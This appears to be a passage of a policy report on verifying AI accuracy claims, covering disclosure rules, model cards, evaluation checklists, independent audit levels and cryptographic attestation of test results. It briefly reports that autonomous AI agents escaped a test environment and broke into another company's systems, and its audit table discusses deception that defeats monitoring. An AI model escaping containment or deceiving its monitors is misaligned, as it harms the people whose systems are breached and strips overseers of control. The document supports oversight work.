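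Other German decisions show the limits of the Munich ruling. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Shortly after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results about imitation perfumes, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*. The Munich publishers succeeded because they could identify false statements that damaged their reputation, a claim that is not available to a user who gets the wrong opening date for a museum.

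### Duties written for AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their developers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges research the law. A breach can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

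Article 15's requirement that developers declare an accuracy figure was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Even once the rule applies, it will not cover most of the products whose claims outsiders have tested. A general chatbot or search summary is not normally high-risk. A legal research tool is high-risk if its developer intends it for judges, but not if lawyers use it to prepare a brief. The Act also leaves the choice of metric largely open, a weakness it shares with the Digital Services Act's rule on moderation software. A developer could declare 95% accuracy on easy cases unless technical standards or regulators require a more realistic test.

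People harmed by a wrong figure will have limited options under the AI Act. The Munich court declined to base its ruling on the Act because it gives people only a right to complain to a regulator, on top of any rights they have under other laws. But a declared figure could help a customer who sues under contract law, since it is a specific promise that testing can disprove.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much smaller set of claims. It bans developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about *catastrophic risk* or how they manage it. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may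 not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

SB 53 would cover a false statement that a model had passed a biological weapons test, but not a false hallucination rate. It also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so it is more lenient than the FTC's rule, which requires evidence even when a company honestly believes its claim. Some leniency makes sense because nobody can measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened. But a $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, so the law's main effect may come from the embarrassment of a public case.

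### Vague praise, disclaimers and private data

US advertising law allows *puffery*, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable customer to take as fact. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably puffery, at least for "aligned", which has no agreed measure. "Most intelligent" is a little riskier, because the same page listed a higher index score for a rival.

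This exemption encourages companies to make vague claims instead of exact ones. Regulators pursued Workado and Pieces over exact numbers, and both companies could have avoided this by calling their products "highly reliable". LexisNexis moved to a vaguer claim when it replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy". If regulators pursue only numbers, cautious companies will publish fewer of them and customers will know less. Florida's suit could reduce this problem if the court treats "safe" and "reliable" as factual claims that need evidence.

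Disclaimers usually offer less protection than companies hope. The FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading headline, because the agency judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. For instance, Thomson Reuters told users to double-check every answer, but that warning would not necessarily excuse its statement about hallucinations, "We avoid that."

Disclaimers worked better in an American defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. The journalist had also quickly discovered that the story was false. This made the case much easier for OpenAI than the Munich one was for Google, since a warning is a better defence when the only reader is well informed than when the readers are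 the general public.

Requiring substantiation could help most with claims that only the developer can check. The FTC and state attorneys general can demand internal documents, so they could examine the traffic data behind OpenAI's claimed 65% to 80% reductions or the ratings behind Google's 45% claim. But they have to choose to request this evidence, and they need staff who can evaluate it. What they learn also tends to remain confidential when a case settles. Much more can become public at trial. Testimony in the antitrust case against Google, which did not concern the 45% claim, revealed that Google's rater experiments were mobile-only.

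## Reporting standards for test results

Regulators can demand a developer's evidence, but customers and researchers usually see only what the developer chooses to publish. Reporting standards list the information that should accompany a score so that readers can interpret it. This should include at least the six parts of a checkable claim (system version, task, sample, scoring rule, comparison and date). Readers also need to know the settings, the margin of error, who ran the test and which other tests the developer ran but did not report.

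### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019. A model card describes how a developer trained a model, how well it performs and which uses it suits. System cards followed in 2022 and were originally meant to explain how a whole product works.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card for software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the software flagged about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. A single overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. Other developers of such software publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

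Developers largely decide what goes into a model card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different settings.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to solve this problem. The software gathers results that developers, researchers and leaderboards have already published and puts them in one format, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

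Each record first identifies what the score measured. For example, "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" turns out to mean its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that test, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The card then answers four questions:

| Question | What the card shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The developer, an outsider or both together | Relies on the testers' own account of their relationship |
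| Has anyone else reported the same score? | Each party's score, with a warning if they differ by more than 5% | Ignores differences due to chance |
| Could an outsider rerun it? | The randomness setting and the maximum answer length, plus the scaffold, test plan and limits for multi-step tasks | Doesn't ask about hardware or random seeds |
| What is missing? | Which of 28 fields are empty, such as the test's purpose or known limitations | Shows whether a field is filled in, not whether the test was sound |

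Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain summary, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The software has processed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. That party was often someone other than the developer. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of those on multi-step tasks and 0.8% of those on safety tests.

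When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could easily be due to chance, since two extra right answers on a 30-question test raise the score by almost 7 points.

On tests that both developers and outsiders reported, the outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' included none. The figure of exactly zero may mean that the software missed settings that developers gave in footnotes.

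### STREAM

STREAM is a checklist for a narrower purpose: reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 items in six groups:

- **Relevance:** the danger the test concerns, the results that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the marking criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
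- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts and tools used to get the model's best performance.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the test and how the testers recruited them, or why such a comparison would not work.
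- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions for future models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist, which all three had helped to write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and were among the most detailed available.

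Some items are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to compare. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of these and missed the other seven. Individually, they did much worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one test, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The Claude report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

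The missing details could change what a score meant. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, 59% on a virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no more capable. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to select every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%.

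Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. On one test, however, the experts had faced a harder version. Anthropic reported a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without giving an example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or making plans.

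None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the prompts and tools, or a clear statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, because when a developer concludes that its model is safe enough to release, readers need to know whether any score would have prevented the release.

### How much developers disclose

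The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from training data to government contracts. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers can't use the developers' own reports to rule out that a model had memorised the answers.

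The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline because the researchers made the criteria stricter and left only nine of the 100 items unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall, which includes a drop from 60 to 31 for Meta. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 the year before to seven. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

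*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It graded from 0 to 3 how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose their sources. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, but an outside study was included because it had tested one of those subjects. Changes over time are better evidence that developers disclose less than they could. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. One interviewee from a developer said environmental figures were lacking because companies "don't want to make themselves look bad".

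*The novelty exposed*, the November 2026 review of 40 reports on models with downloadable weights, found other gaps besides copied comparison scores and a shortage of outside tests. Only four reports mentioned more than one training run, and all four dated from before 2024. The reports made 73 claims that part of a model's design or training was new, but they included a controlled test of that part for only 19 of those claims.

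Language models did the coding for this review. Software checked that every quotation existed, but no person has checked the results. The review's sample also left out models whose documentation didn't link to a paper, so typical practice may be worse than these figures suggest.

### A disclosure for an invented product

Suppose a company advertises that TaxHelper, its chatbot for small businesses, "answers 92% of tax questions correctly". Everything in this disclosure is invented:

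| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version | TaxHelper 2.1, with web search on and the same settings customers get |
| Date | Tested 21–25 September 2026; next test due January 2027 |
| Sample | 1,000 questions drawn at random from 48,000 that UK customers asked in summer 2026. The development team did not see them before the test |
| Definition of error | A wrong amount, deadline or rule, or a missing condition that would change what the customer owes. Declining to answer is not an error, but it doesn't count as correct |
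| Result | 920 correct, 50 wrong, 30 abstentions |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy 92.0% (95% interval 90.2% to 93.5%); errors 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%). Two repeat runs gave accuracies of 91.4% and 92.3% |
| Graders | Two outside accountants, paid by the company, who agreed on 94% of answers. A third settled the rest |
| Comparison | Five accountants without the chatbot got 94% right on 200 of the questions |
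| Failed tests | Payroll questions: 97 of 120 correct (81%), below the company's 90% target. Questions containing a false assumption, from a separate test: corrected in 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Outside results | None yet. Researchers can apply for free access |
| Withdrawal | The company will drop the claim if accuracy falls below 90% in any later test |

The advertised 92% is accurate, but the disclosure would stop a careful customer from relying on it for payroll. The disclosure also shows that in 50 of the 80 cases where TaxHelper didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, a hallucination rate of 62.5%.

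Workado advertised 98% accuracy on all types of text. To fill in the sample row honestly, the company would have had to say which types it had tested.

### Costs, leaks and secrets

Some of these details are expensive to produce. If grading takes five minutes per answer, the two accountants would need about 170 hours between them to grade TaxHelper's 1,000 questions, and the company would have to pay for this again after each major update. Small developers would find this harder than large ones. But much of what reports leave out takes almost no work to report, such as the number of questions or whether a score came from a single run. Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third in the Transparency Index despite being far smaller than Google, which suggests that size isn't the main obstacle.

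Publishing test questions can spoil a benchmark, and detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with dangerous details, such as the name of a pathogen, removed. That seems a good compromise, since readers can learn a lot about a test from one question and developers get very little to train on.

Prompts and tools can be valuable trade secrets, so developers have a better reason to withhold them than to leave out a margin of error. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an outside party has seen them and confirms that the testing was sound. A developer can also state what it is withholding, as *The novelty exposed* recommends, so that readers know what they can't check.

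Fear of criticism may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by publishing its classifier's results by race, while competitors that published nothing avoided it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. Such protection could encourage more cards like OpenAI's, but it shouldn't cover a misleading headline claim just because the developer discloses the weaknesses further down.

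### False or unread disclosures

A company could fill in every row of the TaxHelper table with invented numbers. Evaluation Cards, STREAM and the Transparency Index mainly assess what developers disclose, so someone else has to verify the disclosures through an audit or technical proof. Detailed disclosures still make lying riskier because they give outsiders more to check.

A disclosure can also be true and complete but too long for most people to read. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected averaged about 30,700 words, or more than two hours of reading. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend first identifying who will read a report and what those readers need to decide. They also want AI companies to adopt financial reporting practices, such as using the same methods every year and publishing on a fixed schedule. Partnership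 on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

A customer choosing a tax chatbot probably needs only one page, like the TaxHelper table. The long version is still worth publishing, because specialists can read it for everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, writes analyses of new system cards that are often as long as books.

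## Independent audits and cryptographic proof of test results

An auditor can verify a company's disclosures by examining its unpublished records and repeating its tests. Software can do part of this checking through *attestation*, cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on particular data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for audits of leading AI developers. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work for groups that could carry them out, so they have a stake in the idea. According to the paper, outsiders mostly measure how models behave and seldom verify a particular claim, partly because developers make few claims specific enough to verify.

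### Levels of assurance

The plan has four levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have missed. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
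| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, test logs and staff | Cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
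| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, they rerun a sample of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks would help with many of the disputed claims about chatbots and benchmarks. A level 2 auditor could have seen the ratings behind OpenAI's reported 65% to 80% fall in undesired replies and noticed that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard was not the one developers could download.

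The plan covers safety and security, including harmful errors and emotional dependence on chatbots. It would not cover Google's claim about low-quality search results. Few companies would spend $1 million to confirm one accuracy figure, but a smaller audit could apply the same two checks to it.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes a system that may change the following week, so Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. The certificate would lapse after a fixed period, or be suspended or downgraded if one of those conditions changed significantly. Similarly, an aviation company that no longer meets the requirements for its approval must already apply to amend it.

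Different parts of an AI company need to be audited on different schedules. An auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year and its release decisions whenever it launches a model, while software monitors the model's answers continuously. Under this system, a certificate for the GPT-5 that ChatGPT used in August 2025 would have come up for review that October, when OpenAI replaced the default model.

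Deciding which changes in test scores matter is the hard part, and the field has no agreed threshold. Suppose a company must withdraw its claim if accuracy falls by at least 2 points on a test of 1,000 questions. Even if true accuracy stays at 90%, the measured score will fall by that much about one time in 15 when each round uses new questions. Requiring a larger drop would reduce these false alarms but let more real declines pass.

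### What an auditor needs

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators need to be able to put any question to the model and, ideally, to see its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to repeat and vary their tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

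One recent investigation fell well short of these conditions. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers conducted the only outside inquiry. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. AEF-1 covers evaluations of models, so it may not apply to an inquiry into an incident. Even so, readers have to trust OpenAI about anything the seven questions did not cover.

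Auditors usually ask for more access to a model's internals, and developers usually resist. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access is worth compared with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources in three tasks:

- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing inside the classifier.
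- **Detecting tampering.** The auditor had to tell whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. One layer of internal access was crucial. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, further access did not always help, but more computing power did.

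Most accuracy claims resemble the bias task because they concern how often something happens across many answers. To check one, an auditor mainly needs enough of the right questions. For example, an auditor could estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress from a random sample of conversations, but not from OpenAI's weights. A developer that wants to protect its weights could therefore offer more data instead, unless the auditor has reason to suspect tampering.

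The exact trade-offs may differ in a real audit. The first two tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves, and all the simulated auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack.

Adan and colleagues reviewed 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes to see who controlled the resources. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The study relied on published documents, which may understate what Kenya was able to do.

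The same problem affects better-funded testers. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill can lose access to the next model after publishing one harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point out that this pressure exists even when nobody mentions it.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act also pay for their own audits. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). It reports a two-year randomised trial at factories in Gujarat, India, run with the state's pollution regulator and funded by research bodies including the US National Science Foundation.

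Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to a later research summary by Duflo and colleagues, and many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

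The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. The other 233 got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent technical staff re-checked a random 20% of each auditor's readings, without warning.
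4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

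Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. This matters for AI because most proposals would adopt only one or two of the changes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, for example, proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. A common fund would weaken auditors' ties to any one company. But if developers could still choose their auditors, or nobody re-checked the results, the plan would leave out much of what was tested in the Gujarat trial.

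### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The journal article warns that its results may not apply to other sectors, while the research summary says it seems reasonable to expect similar results there. The basic conflict of interest is the same in AI, but three differences would make the reform harder to copy.

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against a legal limit. AI auditors would often have to decide first what counts as an error, and two honest teams could disagree, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies did about a quarter of the time. Re-checks would work best for claims with a fixed scoring rule. Such re-checks could be easier than Gujarat's, because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

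The market is also much smaller. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of leading models, and many experts own shares in AI companies. With so few people to choose from, a random draw would often pick an auditor who has a conflict of interest or lacks the right expertise.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that refused an audit, but audits of AI developers are mostly voluntary, and a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline. Illinois will have the first US requirement of this kind. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the state will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will be much like the one that produced false reports in Gujarat,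 unless regulators add random re-checks.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay for audits, because they found little evidence on the alternatives. The options they list include levies on the industry and payment by regulators or insurers. Insurers look promising because they lose money when an audit understates a risk, though only for harms they cover.

### How attestation works

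An auditor may confirm that a model scored 90%, but a customer can't tell whether the company serves that same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that it does. The system uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and *hashes*, short digital fingerprints that change if even one number in a file changes.

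1. The protected environment starts from publicly known software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement showing which software is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check that statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The test runs on the model in an isolated compartment and produces one overall score.
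4. The environment signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the exact weights, test code and questions, and publishes it in a log.
5. When a customer uses the model, another protected environment compares the hash of its weights with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signature linking it to the audited model and its score.

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they had to compress to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests.

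| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip (GPU), uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Protection itself roughly doubled the cost. The paper gives a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor. At the listed prices, the protected processor cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

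A single audit would still be cheap. Running all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at 200 tokens each would cost about $50, though it would take more than five days. Serving customers this way would be harder, because a 300-token reply would take almost three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but had not built that version. Such GPUs could not yet split one model across several chips, so the largest models would not fit.

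Another method, the *zero-knowledge proof*, lets a developer prove mathematically, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced an output. It does not require trust in a chip maker, but it is orders of magnitude slower.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a score came from running specific code and test questions on specific model weights. OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, but that score came from a different version than the one the company later sold. With signed test results, customers could have seen that no signed record linked the released model to that score.

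This proof depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected environments. In the prototype, everyone also has to trust Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, which would make a false result harder to produce. But it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model weights or test questions, since they would only need to break into one of the systems.

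The signature also covers only part of what most customers use. ChatGPT includes a router, instructions, safety filters and web search as well as a model, and Google's AI Overviews depend on web pages that change every day. Developers could put more of the software inside the protected environment, but they can't stop web pages from changing. Compression is a smaller problem. The system can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two are equally accurate. In the prototype, the compressed version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU.

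Above all, a signature can't prove that the test measures what customers care about. Workado would have misled customers by advertising 98% accuracy for every kind of text, even if it had a valid signature for that score on academic abstracts. Someone has to read the questions and the scoring rule and compare them with the advertised use. This is harder if the attested test stays secret, because outsiders see only its hash.

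### Secret questions and tests planned in advance

In July, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment to keep the test questions out of training data. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST will publish the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images, so the programme does not yet test the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

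Forum AI, which tested chatbots' election answers in 2026, also keeps its questions private. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company publishes its grading standards and how it checks them. It aims to keep 65% of the questions the same from round to round, so results stay comparable, and replaces the rest as the news changes. It fixes the core set before each run, so it can't drop questions after seeing how a model did.

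Forum AI's published checks compare its automated graders with human experts in judging source quality and neutrality. They do not show how reliably the graders catch factual errors, which matters more for a claim about accuracy.

A test also becomes less secret each time an evaluator sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on those questions without permission. They also suggest adding distinctive marker text to a test, so that evaluators can check whether a model has learned that text. Running the test in a protected environment would replace the promise with a technical barrier.

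Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a tester or developer from choosing the best of many results. If a company compares two equally good models in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance of at least one false improvement is 64%. If the company must *preregister* its test by publishing the question, the measure and the standard for success beforehand, it can't present one favorable result as if it were the only comparison.

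Preregistration, as in the Stanford and Yale study of legal research tools, can also reassure developers that outside testers have not picked questions to suit their own case. But a company can run a test privately, register it once it knows the result and then repeat it. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing new questions after the registration.

### What is in use today

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
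|---|---|
| Outside tests through public access | Common |
| Outside tests with early or deeper access | Voluntary, at a few developers |
| Legally required audits | In force for large platforms in the EU; due in Illinois in 2028 |
| Certificates that lapse when a model changes | Proposed for leading AI models |
| Random assignment and central payment of auditors | Proposed in part |
| Attestation of test results | Prototypes and small trials |
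| Secret test sets | In regular use |
| Preregistered tests | Occasional, mainly by academics |

The research non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review as one of the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. Attestation has gone a little beyond the Cambridge prototype. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related system from OpenMined, but only with small models that no customers use.

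The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* as guidance for third-party evaluators.

### Developers' objections

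The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agrees that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise. But it treats them as a complement to developers' own tests, to be used "where appropriate". This wording leaves most of the choice to developers, who have the least reason to invite an audit when a claim is weak.

Security is the strongest reason for caution, because auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets, users' private conversations or the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary queries can help a rival copy a model or extract some of its training data. Other industries manage similar risks by having auditors work on site, on monitored computers, and by splitting sensitive material between teams. These risks justify limiting what an auditor can take away or publish, but not letting the company choose the auditor's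 questions.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The Illinois law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $600,000 audit is less than 0.12% of that revenue. The same bill could deter a start-up from launching a product, so a cheaper check of one claim makes more sense for start-ups.

Delay is a harder problem because a level 2 audit takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. The auditor's findings about how the developer runs and reports its tests would stay useful for longer than any score. To keep the score current, the developer would need a short test that an outsider can repeat on every new version.
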